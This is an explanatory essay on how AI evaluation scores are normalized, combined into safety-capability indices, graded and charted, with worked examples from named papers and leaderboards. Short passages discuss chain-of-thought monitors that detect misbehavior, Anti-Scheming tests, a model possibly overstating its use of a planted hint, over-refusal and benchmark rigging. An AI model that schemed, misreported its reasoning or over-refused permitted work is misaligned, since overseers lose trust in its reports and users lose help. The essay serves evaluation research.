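*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four open models on 22 sets of tasks from the CALAMITA benchmarking project. The results are grouped by ability, such as reasoning or translation. One chart shows the plain mean for each ability, and another shows the mean after min–max normalization on each task, with every model getting 0.5 if they all tie. The researchers note that the min–max scores depend on which models they compared. They decided against z-scores, which they considered unstable and hard to interpret with so few models.

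For English-to-Italian translation, the four models scored between 85.56 and 88.95 on COMET, which measures whether a translation keeps the meaning. Their accuracy at spotting implausible stories ranged from 38.20% to 87.64%. Min–max rescales both ranges to 0 to 1, so only the raw scores show that the models were nearly equal in translation but far apart in spotting implausible stories. However, raw scores depend heavily on the choice of metric. The largest model scored 88.95 on COMET and 41.59 on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, for the same translations.

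Nissim and colleagues report that the two charts often rank the strong models similarly but differ on machine translation. They take this as a sign that a model can have a high average without consistently beating the others. A reader who saw only one chart would not know that the ranking depended on the method.

Ioannou and colleagues normalized scores across languages instead of models, to see in which languages the models did best. They warn that min–max may exaggerate small differences, especially when a dataset covers few languages. For example, they tested models on LEXam, a set of law exam questions in English and German. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 48% in English and 40% in German, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74% and 51%. Min–max gives English 1 and German 0 for both models, so a gap of 8 points looks the same as a gap of 23.

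For this reason, the researchers used z-scores in the per-dataset part of their chart. They limited the z-scores to between −2 and 2 and rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1. This makes the contrast less extreme but still hides the size of the gap. With only two values, the mean is halfway between them and the population standard deviation is half the gap, so the z-scores are always 1 and −1. After rescaling, the better language gets 0.75 and the worse one 0.25, whether the gap is 23 points or a tenth of a point.

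Adding more languages doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned topics to European Union laws in six languages, its scores ranged only from 0.18 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Min–max normalization stretches that 0.03 range over the whole scale. Ioannou and colleagues sensibly recommend reading their normalized scores as overall trends rather than exact values, but a trend based on such small differences may not be reliable either.

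### Fixed references and references from the panel

Fixed references avoid the reversal between A and B, because adding C or D no longer changes the other scores. Some metrics have natural references. *Plex* (2022), a study of how reliable models are, averages many metrics after using each one's lower and upper bounds to rescale it to 0–100. Accuracy needs no change. For calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, *Plex* subtracts the error from 100. For log-loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, it uses zero as the best value and the loss from spreading probability evenly over all answers as the worst. That "worst" value is a reference point and not a true limit, because a model that is confidently wrong can do worse.

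Natural bounds can be a poor guide to which differences matter. If every serious model scores between 95 and 99 on a safety test, a scale from 0 to 100 gives the test almost no effect on how the models' averages compare. An evaluator could instead set the references at 80 and 100 for safety and at 50 and 100 for capability. One capability point then counts as much as 0.4 safety points (20/50), and A beats B by 0.55 to 0.54. With references of 0 and 100 on both metrics, B wins. The evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give safety, but fixed references make that decision visible and keep it from changing when someone adds a model.

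Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise that uses other models' scores as references. The lower reference is the score of a model that the company wanted its own model, Beam, to match or exceed. The upper reference is the score of a stronger model that served as the current target. The lower reference maps to 0 and the upper to 1, and scores outside the references can fall below 0 or above 1. The company averaged the results within categories, including safety, and then averaged the categories with equal weight. It used the overall score to compare versions of Beam and as a target to improve during development.

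Reflection AI replaced the upper reference with stronger models during development, and it cautions that totals are directly comparable only when they use the same references. In an invented example, the lower reference scores 60 on coding and 80 on safety, and the upper reference scores 80 and 90. A version of the model that scores 70 and 85 gets a normalized score of 0.5 on both. If a new upper reference scores 90 on coding and still 90 on safety, the same version's normalized coding score drops to 0.33, and its total falls from 0.5 to 0.42.

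The new target also changes which tradeoffs look worthwhile. A training change that gains 4 coding points and loses 1.5 safety points raises the total under the old references, since 4/20 is more than 1.5/10, but lowers it under the new ones, since 4/30 is less than 1.5/10. A developer that aims for the highest total would keep the change one month and reject it the next, even if its view of safety stayed the same.

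When the references are taken from models, the stronger model may score below the lower reference on a safety test. The denominator is then negative, and a safer model gets a worse normalized score. The references also have measurement error. Reflection AI treats them as exact when it computes confidence intervals, and lists this error among the kinds of uncertainty that the intervals leave out.

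Normalizing against good reference values does not make two metrics measure comparable things. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) normalizes all the metrics for each aspect of quality in the same way, but treats its averages as descriptive summaries because normalization alone does not guarantee that metrics are fully comparable.

| | Fixed references | References from the panel |
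|---|---|---|
| Adding a model | Leaves all earlier scores alone | Can change every score and the winner |
| Comparing separate reports | Possible if they share the tests and references | Generally impossible from the normalized scores |
| Choosing the references | Requires knowledge of each metric and a defensible choice | Automatic once the panel is set |
| Aging | Scores can bunch at the top as models improve | The scale adjusts to the current models |

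Panel references are most useful for a quick look at one set of models, particularly on metrics with no natural upper limit, such as tasks completed per hour. Fixed references are better for tracking a tradeoff over successive models, because only a change in the model or the test can then change the score. An evaluator who uses min–max can publish the lowest and highest raw scores on each metric. Given ranges of 60 to 84 on capability and 86 to 90 on safety, a reader can work out that one capability point counted as much as 0.17 safety points in the index, and decide whether that is reasonable.

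## Combining safety and capability into one index

An evaluator who has put safety and capability on a common scale can combine them into a composite index, which is one number computed from several metrics. Like normalization, every composite index sets an exchange rate between metrics. Model X scores 0.9 on capability and 0.3 on safety, and model Y scores 0.6 on both. They tie at 0.6 on the plain average because it weights safety and capability equally. A different formula would set a different rate and could rank one model above the other.

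### Types of mean

Let c be a model's capability score, s its safety score and w the share of the weight that goes to capability. The two most common ways to combine them are the weighted arithmetic mean and the weighted geometric mean:

$$A = wc + (1-w)s \qquad\qquad G = c^{\,w}\, s^{\,1-w}$$

Under the arithmetic mean, with weight w on capability, X scores 0.3 + 0.6w and Y scores 0.6 at any weight, so X ranks higher only if capability gets more than half the weight. A one-point gain in capability offsets a loss of w/(1 − w) points in safety, whatever the model's current scores.

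Under the geometric mean with equal weights, X scores √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.52 and Y scores 0.60. The exchange rate now depends on the model's safety score s and capability score c. One extra capability point is worth s/c safety points, which is one third of a point for X and one point for Y. X beats Y only if capability gets more than about 63% of the weight. A model that scores zero on any metric scores zero overall.

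| Way of combining, with equal weights | X | Y | Worth of one capability point to X, in safety points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |

Each successive row of the table lets strong capability offset less of a safety deficit. The OECD handbook on composite indicators warns that the weights in an average are rates of substitution, although people often choose them to reflect importance. It also notes that a geometric mean gives a country more reason to improve its weakest indicators. By the same logic, the developer of X would gain more under a geometric mean from improving safety than from improving capability.

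The geometric mean is also flawed, because the ranking it gives can depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. X fails at rates of 0.1 on capability and 0.7 on safety, and Y fails at a rate of 0.4 on both. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 0.26 for X and 0.40 for Y, so X ranks higher, since lower is better here. The arithmetic mean of the failure rates is 0.4 for both, so they still tie.

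### RepBend's "Overall" score

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced RepBend, a training method that pushes a model's internal representations of unsafe text away from their original state. They compared it with other safety methods by an "Overall" score:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{(100 - \text{attack success rate}) + \text{compliance with harmless prompts} + \text{capability}}{3}$$

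The attack success rate is the average rate of harmful responses across eight kinds of attack. Compliance with harmless prompts is the average of two test sets, and capability is the average of eight benchmarks. Because the index weights these three scores equally, each capability benchmark has 1/24 of the weight and each harmless-prompt set has 1/6. One point on a harmless-prompt set therefore counts as much as four points on a mathematics or coding test.

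On Mistral 7B, RepBend scored 81.23 and the runner-up, Circuit Breaker, scored 77.34. Their ranking hardly depends on the weights, because RepBend was 16.0 points better on safety but only 3.0 points worse on harmless prompts and 1.3 points worse on capability. If the last two share the remaining weight equally, Circuit Breaker scores higher only when safety has less than about 12% of the total weight.

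The result for a smaller model, Gemma2 2B, is much more sensitive to the choice of weights. RepBend raised safety by 16.2 points and lowered compliance with harmless prompts by 12.2, while capability barely changed. The Overall score combines these changes into a small improvement, from 78.12 to 79.51, and so hides the tradeoff. The original model would score higher if compliance with harmless prompts had a little over 40% of the weight instead of a third. A developer of a customer-service chatbot could reasonably choose such a weight.

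An average cannot show which models are on the Pareto frontier, although Yousefpour and colleagues present their averaged Overall score as a way to see the frontier more easily. The original Mistral model has the lowest Overall score, 63.81, yet no trained version dominates it, because it has the highest capability and the highest rate of compliance with harmless prompts.

Three of the published Mistral totals also disagree with the formula. The NPO method has a total of 74.52, but its components average 72.52. R2D2 has 72.67 instead of 69.18, and a public version of Circuit Breaker has 73.62 instead of 77.11. Swapping the two models' capability scores would make the last two totals match the formula, so the mistake could be in the totals or in the capability column. RepBend ranks first either way. But if the components are correct, the public Circuit Breaker model scores almost the same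 as the version the researchers trained. Readers can find such errors only when a table includes the components as well as the index.

### High scores for useless policies

Some formulas give a good score to a system that makes no distinctions at all. R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of AI agents at work, asks a model to label each record safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

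$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision P is the share of records labeled unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall R is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply π, the share of unsafe records in the benchmark. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, found that this beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The same program would score 0.18 if 10% of the records were unsafe and 0.95 if 90% were, so an F1 score means little without the share of unsafe records.

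Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the true positive rate (another name for recall) and the true negative rate, the share of safe records that the model labels safe. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Multiplying the two rates instead is stricter and gives such a model zero. The table compares these formulas on R-Judge. The two models' true positive rates, the products of the rates and Llama's F1 are calculated from the rounded rates that Wang and colleagues published.

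| Policy or model | True positive rate | True negative rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Product of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 | 0.04 | about 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

o3-mini scores about the same on F1 as Llama-3.1-8B, which labeled 96% of the safe records unsafe. The other two formulas put o3-mini far ahead, but neither is right for every purpose. A developer who sends every flagged record to a human reviewer may prefer a model that flags too much to one that misses 45% of the unsafe records.

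OpenAI uses a metric of the product type, called g-mean², for chain-of-thought monitorability. This is how well a second model can detect misbehavior by reading the first model's written reasoning. The GPT-5.4 card says only that g-mean² depends on the true positive and true negative rates, and other papers give two versions of the formula. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the simple product of the two rates. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a longer formula for tests in which researchers add a cue, such as a hint toward a particular answer:

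$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}_{\text{mc}} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{0} \times \text{TNR}_{1}}$$

TNR₀ is the true negative rate without the cue. TNR₁ is the rate when the cue is present but the model does not give the cued answer. Researchers cannot tell whether the cue caused any single answer, so they calculate the true positive rate (TPR) from the minimum fraction of cued answers that a useful monitor should flag. With a TPR of 0.8, a TNR₀ of 0.9 and a TNR₁ of 0.4, the longer formula gives 0.48, while the simple product gives 0.52 if the two groups are the same size and the evaluator pools them.

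### Choosing the components

An index that weights its metrics equally can still weight the underlying abilities unequally. Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard averages six benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, across 4,576 models. Whatever those two tests have in common therefore gets a third of the total weight, while each of the other four tests gets a sixth.

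To estimate how many separate signals a set of scores contains, Sha and Zhao calculate its effective dimensionality:

$$ED = \frac{1}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_n^2}$$

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the shares of the variation among the models along each of n uncorrelated directions. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 6 if it is split equally among six. The leaderboard's six scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.7. The choice of weights still matters a great deal. The top model changed 38% of the time under random weightings, and the model that leads under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, a mathematics test.

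A correlation between two tests can depend on which models are included, so it is weak evidence that the tests measure the same ability. Scores on MATH and MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, have a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size. Two safety tests could likewise correlate across existing models and then stop correlating when a developer trains on only one of them, which is a good reason to keep both.

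A negative correlation between safety and capability limits how well one index can represent both. If two metrics have a correlation of r, no single number can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. At r = −0.64, the limit is 0.42. The stronger the tradeoff within a panel, the less a reader can infer about both metrics from the index.

Some components of an index are partly based on estimates. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety research, includes an illustrative comparison of ten models on seven indicators and marks 13 of the 70 scores as estimated. A separate table that classifies the scores by source lists 27 as indirect values, including eight of the ten scores for resistance to 100 repeated attacks. An average reported to two decimal places doesn't show which scores were measured and which were estimated.

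The same comparison uses a safety composite that averages four scores for the models' behavior with two for their developers' transparency and auditability. Gemini 3 leads Llama 4 by 0.03 on behavior alone but by 0.08 on the composite. Across the whole panel, the gap between closed and open-weight models grows from 0.11 to 0.16. Transparency may deserve credit, but someone choosing a model that resists attacks would want the behavior-only figures. The survey recommends reporting capability, behavior and disclosure separately.

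Evaluators also drop components between editions. GPT-5.4 had substantially lower monitorability than GPT-5 on the Memory tests and on a second group of tests, where the drop came entirely from a test called Anti-Scheming. OpenAI said it would leave Memory and Anti-Scheming out of future system cards until it had better versions.

OpenAI's reasons concern how it graded the tests. In Anti-Scheming, the monitor checked for generally suspicious behavior, while a separate grader checked for one specific kind of misconduct, so the two could disagree even when the reasoning was easy to read. That test also had few positive cases. In Memory, the model's reasoning often referred to a planted hint and the monitor flagged it, but the grader detected no effect on the final answer and counted the flag as a false alarm. OpenAI could not fully rule out that the model was overstating its use of the hint.

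These explanations are plausible, and OpenAI published the bad results along with them. But a developer is more likely to look for flaws in tests its model did badly on. If it removes flawed tests mainly from that group, its average will rise even if its models do not improve. A fair comparison with a later card would require recalculating GPT-5.4's average without the two tests.

### Tasks as voters

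An evaluator can try to avoid exchange rates by using only the order of the models on each task. Each task then acts as a voter who ranks the models from best to worst, and the leaderboard is the result of the election. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all of the following conditions when there are at least two voters and three candidates:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
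- The result is a consistent ranking. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every voter puts A above B, the result does too.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Majority voting between pairs of models can break the consistency condition. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM, Stanford University's collection of language-model tests. It compares three models on formal logic questions by accuracy, response time and output length, counting shorter times and outputs as better.

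| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so there is no majority winner. A search through combinations of three accuracy and efficiency metrics found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

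Arrow's theorem does not cover an average of raw scores, because an average uses the size of each difference as well as the order. An average always produces a consistent ranking, and adding a new model cannot change the order of two old ones. However, the evaluator has to decide how many seconds of response time are worth one point of accuracy. An index that uses only the order of the models on each metric avoids such exchange rates, but it must violate one of Arrow's conditions.

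*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. The experiment started with two random systems from the GLUE language benchmark and added others one at a time, up to 30. The order never changed under the arithmetic mean. It changed about eight times per run on average under the Borda count, which gives points for each position in a ranking, and about three times under Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise majority wins and losses.

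The impossibility disappears if the metrics' rankings follow certain patterns, because Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* proves this for three patterns, including single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that every metric ranks one model first and ranks the others lower the farther they are from it on either side. Majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, and the order of any two models does not depend on the others.

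A set of chatbots that differ mainly in caution might fit this pattern. The most permissive chatbot would score highest on a test of compliance with harmless requests, the most cautious would score highest on a test of refusals of dangerous requests, and user satisfaction might peak somewhere in between. If so, the chatbot with the highest user satisfaction would win, because satisfaction is the middle metric of the three. Adding two more compliance tests would move the winner toward the permissive end, so the balance between caution and permissiveness still depends on the choice of metrics.

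Gordienko and colleagues tested the pattern on 3,486 combinations of model sets and metric sets from HELM. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 combinations (41%), so evaluators should check for it in their own data before relying on majority voting.

### Mean win rate

Mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats, produces the same ranking as the Borda count if there are no ties. It lets an evaluator combine accuracy, seconds and bytes without converting them, but it discards the size of every win. A model with a harmful-response rate of 0.2% loses to one with 0.1% just as a model with 40% does.

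A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are included. *Beyond Arrow* ranks 15 models on a history test by their average position on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. Llama-2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus lost a place on time. Adding models in this way reversed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

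HELM first adopted mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. In 2025 its Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores. The maintainers explained that win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with tiny differences in scores.

A later result favors mean win rate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied developers who train a model on the test questions. For each model on a leaderboard, they calculated the smallest number of tasks on which its developer would have to cheat to move it into first place, assuming that cheating raises a task's score to 100% and leaves the other scores unchanged.

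| Ranking rule | Median tasks needed, BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | Median subjects needed, MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median score | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

Under the arithmetic mean, a developer can offset many small deficits by raising a few very low scores to 100%. Mean win rate counts a large win on a task the same as a narrow one, so a model has to win on almost every task to score well.

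The medians mostly describe weak models, because most of the 4,507 models are far from the top. Strong models are the most likely to reach first place by cheating on a few tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place by cheating on five or fewer tasks under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap widely, so mean win rate has no clear advantage over pairwise majority in these cases. A rule that is hard to rig may also still poorly predict how much harm a model would do.

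### Safety grades

Some organizations publish their results as grades. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It mainly covers company practices, such as whistleblower protection, military use and published safety plans. Only four of the indicators are sets of model safety benchmarks.

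Seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains equally. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so if an expert weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one Existential Safety indicator would count 2.5 times as much as one Information Sharing indicator. Averaging the domains also lets openness offset weak preparation for extreme risks. Anthropic's overall C+, for example, includes a B+ for Information Sharing and a D+ for Existential Safety.

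Letter grades can make tiny changes look important. In the 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. In the 2026 edition it scored 2.28 and received a C, because the boundary is at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. If five experts grade each domain, three of them each lowering one grade by a single step would reduce a company's total by 0.03. The institute also added two indicators and one panel member between the editions, so OpenAI's lower grade is not good evidence that its practices got worse.

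AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots by the share of their responses that violate its safety standard. It has more than 24,000 test prompts per language in 12 hazard categories. Specially tuned AI evaluators judge the responses. Four of the five grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

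| Grade | Violating responses | Range if the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% |

A chatbot with a violation rate of 2.5% would be graded Good in this example. If better small models later brought the reference rate down to 1%, the same chatbot would be only Fair. The grades therefore show how a chatbot compares with what is currently achievable, except for Excellent, which corresponds to a fixed level of safety.

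The AILuminate benchmark also has implicit exchange rates between harms. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced it, lists hazard categories ranging from indiscriminate weapons to defamation. A simple percentage of violating responses counts one bad answer about nerve gas the same as one libelous sentence. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so readers can apply their own priorities. However, the grades do not measure over-refusal, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would be graded Excellent.

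### The case for and against a single number

The OECD handbook supports composite indices because they summarize complicated subjects, are easier to interpret than a long list of indicators and help the public hold governments to account. Makers of AI safety grades give similar reasons. The Future of Life Institute wants to make companies' practices comparable so that companies will improve them to protect their reputations. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, describes grades as something "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

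Another argument for an index is that developers have to weigh safety against capability even without one. A developer choosing whether to release X or Y must decide whether X's extra capability justifies its lower safety. A published formula at least lets other people see how the two are weighted and object.

The handbook also warns that an index can hide serious failings in some dimensions, invite simplistic conclusions and be used to support a policy its makers already wanted. Rofin and colleagues question whether good performance on one criterion should ever make up for bad performance on another. The objection is especially strong for safety. Most people would not accept instructions for a biological weapon in return for better poetry, but an arithmetic mean allows that trade whenever poetry has any weight. A developer can prevent it by setting a minimum safety score and using the index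 only to choose among models that pass.

An index is easiest to justify when the same model wins under any reasonable weights, as RepBend does on Mistral 7B. It is least useful for describing an alignment tradeoff, because averaging cancels gains against losses. A developer deciding whether to apply RepBend to Gemma2 2B needs to know about the 16-point gain in safety and the 12-point loss on harmless prompts, but the Overall score shows only a rise of 1.4.

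## Bars, axis limits and the direction of "better"

An evaluator can draw a separate bar for each metric so that gains and losses don't cancel out in an index. Readers then have to judge the size of each gain and loss themselves. Their judgment depends on where the axis starts and ends, which way it runs, and the visual encoding, which is the property (such as position, length or area) that represents a number.

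### Position, length, angle and area

Cleveland and McGill (1984) describe the classic experiment on encodings in *Graphical Perception*. They showed people charts with two marked values and asked what percentage the smaller value was of the larger. Some charts let people compare positions on a common scale, while others made them compare lengths that started at different heights, as in stacked bars.

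Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the test online, with 50 people judging each of 70 charts, and added pie charts and bubble charts. Both studies measured mistakes on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{error} = \log_2\left(|\text{judged percentage} - \text{true percentage}| + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)$$

Each extra unit of error means the judgment is off by roughly twice as many percentage points. Someone who judges 50% to be 54% has an error of about 2, and someone who judges it to be 58% has an error of about 3. The average errors in both studies were between 1 and 3.5, so typical judgments were off by about 2 to 11 percentage points.

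Position was significantly more accurate than length in both studies. In the online study, angle was less accurate than position, and area was less accurate than angle. Theory predicted that angle would also be less accurate than length, but Heer and Bostock did not find this. Cleveland and McGill did in a later study, *An experiment in graphical perception*, where the order from most to least accurate was position, length, angle and area. These rankings describe an average reader, and Davis, Pu and colleagues point out that individuals may differ.

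Participants in the online study misidentified the smaller value in only 14 of 3,481 answers. The encoding therefore mostly affects how large a difference seems, and judging an alignment tradeoff usually depends on the size of the difference.

An encoding that attracts attention can still be hard to read accurately. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and Seo) found that people detected differences in area most often but estimated them poorly. This is a concern for the polygons in radar charts. Length was among the most accurate encodings but only moderately noticeable.

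A bar shows its value by both its length and the position of its end. The two match when the axis starts at zero. Even then, readers weighing a gain in safety against a loss in capability must compare two gaps in different parts of the chart, without a common baseline to line them up on.

### Shortened axes

In the earlier example, safety training raises safe responses from 98% to 99% and lowers accuracy from 85% to 80%. The bars end at the correct values wherever the axes start, but the starting points change how large each difference looks. If both axes start at zero, the safety bar grows by 1% and the accuracy bar shrinks by 6%. If only the accuracy axis starts at 75%, the accuracy bar shrinks by half and the training looks very harmful. If only the safety axis starts at 97%, the safety bar doubles and the training looks very successful.

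In general, if an axis starts at t, the bar for a value a is this many times as long as the bar for a value b:

$$\frac{a-t}{b-t}$$

*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015) tested four deceptive designs online. People rated the difference between bars as greater when the axis did not start at zero.

*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) tested whether the effect of truncation depends on the type of chart. The study analyzed ratings from 39 people, who each saw 48 bar and line charts with axes starting at 0%, 25% or 50%. They rated how different the values were, or how quickly they were changing, on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with each higher starting point. Starting at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points, with no significant difference between bars and lines.

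In a second experiment, with 31 people, Correll and colleagues marked the missing part of the axis with either a visible break in the axis and bars or bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither design produced significantly different ratings from ordinary shortened bars, but the result was borderline, so the marks may have a small effect.

A third experiment checked whether people were misreading the numbers. Before giving each rating, 25 participants typed in the values of the first and last bars. They did not reliably overestimate the change, but they still rated it as more severe on shorter axes. A reader can therefore know that accuracy fell from 85% to 80% and still think the loss is more serious than it is.

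Warnings and expertise give readers only limited protection against shortened axes. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that 83.5% of participants across five studies saw differences as larger when the axis was shortened. The effect persisted after the researchers taught participants about it, and skill at reading graphs did not predict its size. PhD students were susceptible too, although those in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant when they had no warning. AI researchers are probably similarly susceptible.

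### Right and wrong answers

Ratings measure impressions, so error rates are also useful. *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 types of misleading graph with ordinary versions of the same data. It analyzed answers from 68 undergraduates, who each saw 112 graphs and were told to read them quickly. The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the types.

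| Graph and change | Ordinary version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, vertical axis starts above zero | 87% | 61% |
| Lines, vertical axis starts above zero | 88% | 59% |
| Bars, vertical axis ends far too high | 90% | 92% |
| Lines, vertical axis reversed | 97% | 17% |
| Scatter plot, horizontal axis reversed | 98% | 27% |
| Scatter plot, logarithmic vertical axis | 98% | 37% |

Rho and colleagues call the effect of shortened axes negligible, based on odds ratios of 1.44 for bars and 1.51 for lines. Those figures are close to the ratios of the accuracies, 1.42 and 1.49. For bars, the odds of a correct answer fell from 6.5 to 1.6, a ratio of about 4.2, which is a medium effect on the paper's scale. A fall of 26 percentage points in accuracy is also not negligible. The questions varied between graph types, so the results are better evidence that a change causes mistakes than that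 one change is worse than another.

*To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) found a smaller effect that depended on the task. Each of the 122 participants did one of four tasks with grouped bar charts. Shortening the axis made almost no difference when people judged which of two gaps was larger. When they judged which of two percentage changes was larger, the effect depended on whether the shortened bars made the smaller change look larger.

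Suppose one model improves from 60 to 75 on a test and another improves from 50 to 60. The first improves more in relative terms, by 25% compared with 20%. On an axis that starts at 40, however, the first model's bar grows by 75% and the second's by 100%. The order reverses for any starting point between 30 and 50, so an axis that starts below 30 would be safer.

Participants were 12.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than with a full axis when the order reversed (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5 points), but about as accurate when the order stayed the same. Long and Kay's participants practiced first and received feedback, while Rho's students worked quickly, which may explain why the students made more mistakes. People skimming a model announcement are probably more like the students.

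### When a shortened axis is right

A zero baseline can also mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global temperatures with an axis that starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes the warming trend almost invisible. A zero baseline can similarly hide improvement in a safety score near 100%. On a full axis, the bar for GPT-6 Astra's robustness to prompt injection would grow by only 4%, although the rate of successful attacks fell by a factor of 18.

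Many guides to chart design require a zero baseline for bars but not for lines or dots, because a bar shows its value by length and a dot by position. On an axis from 95% to 100%, a bar for 98% is three times as long as one for 96%, although the values differ by about 2%. Dots for the same values would still be in the correct positions. Yet Correll and colleagues found that truncated line charts exaggerated differences about as much as truncated bar charts did, so replacing bars with dots might not change readers' impressions much.

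Correll and colleagues argue that there is no general truth about how large a difference should look, so designers have to decide which differences matter. They do not conclude that every axis should start at zero, and they cite an experiment in which people classified effect sizes most accurately when the axis covered 1.5 standard deviations.

This argument supports shortening the axis when a small difference has large consequences, such as a one-point change in the success rate of attacks on a widely used agent, but not when the difference could easily be noise, such as one point on a test of 200 prompts. Long and Kay recommend a shortened axis when the designer knows that readers will compare gaps. When the designer doesn't know what readers will compare, Long and Kay think a fixed shortened axis in a static chart is probably inappropriate. This second case includes most published AI figures,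 since some readers want to know how many points a model gained and others want to know by what factor its failures fell.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by plotting failures instead of successes. The prompt-injection bars would then differ greatly in length even on an axis that starts at zero. A tradeoff chart should show failures for both metrics, though, because plotting harmful responses next to correct answers would make the safety gain look much larger than the capability loss.

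### Reversed axes

The best-known reversed axis is in a 2014 Reuters line chart of gun deaths in Florida. Its vertical axis has larger numbers at the bottom, so gun murders seem to fall after the state's "stand your ground" law when they actually rose. *Misinformed by Visualization* (Lo, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) found 19 examples of reversed axes among 1,143 flawed charts collected online, and 11 of the 19 were copies of the Florida chart. The researchers searched for charts that people had already called misleading, so they may have missed subtler cases.

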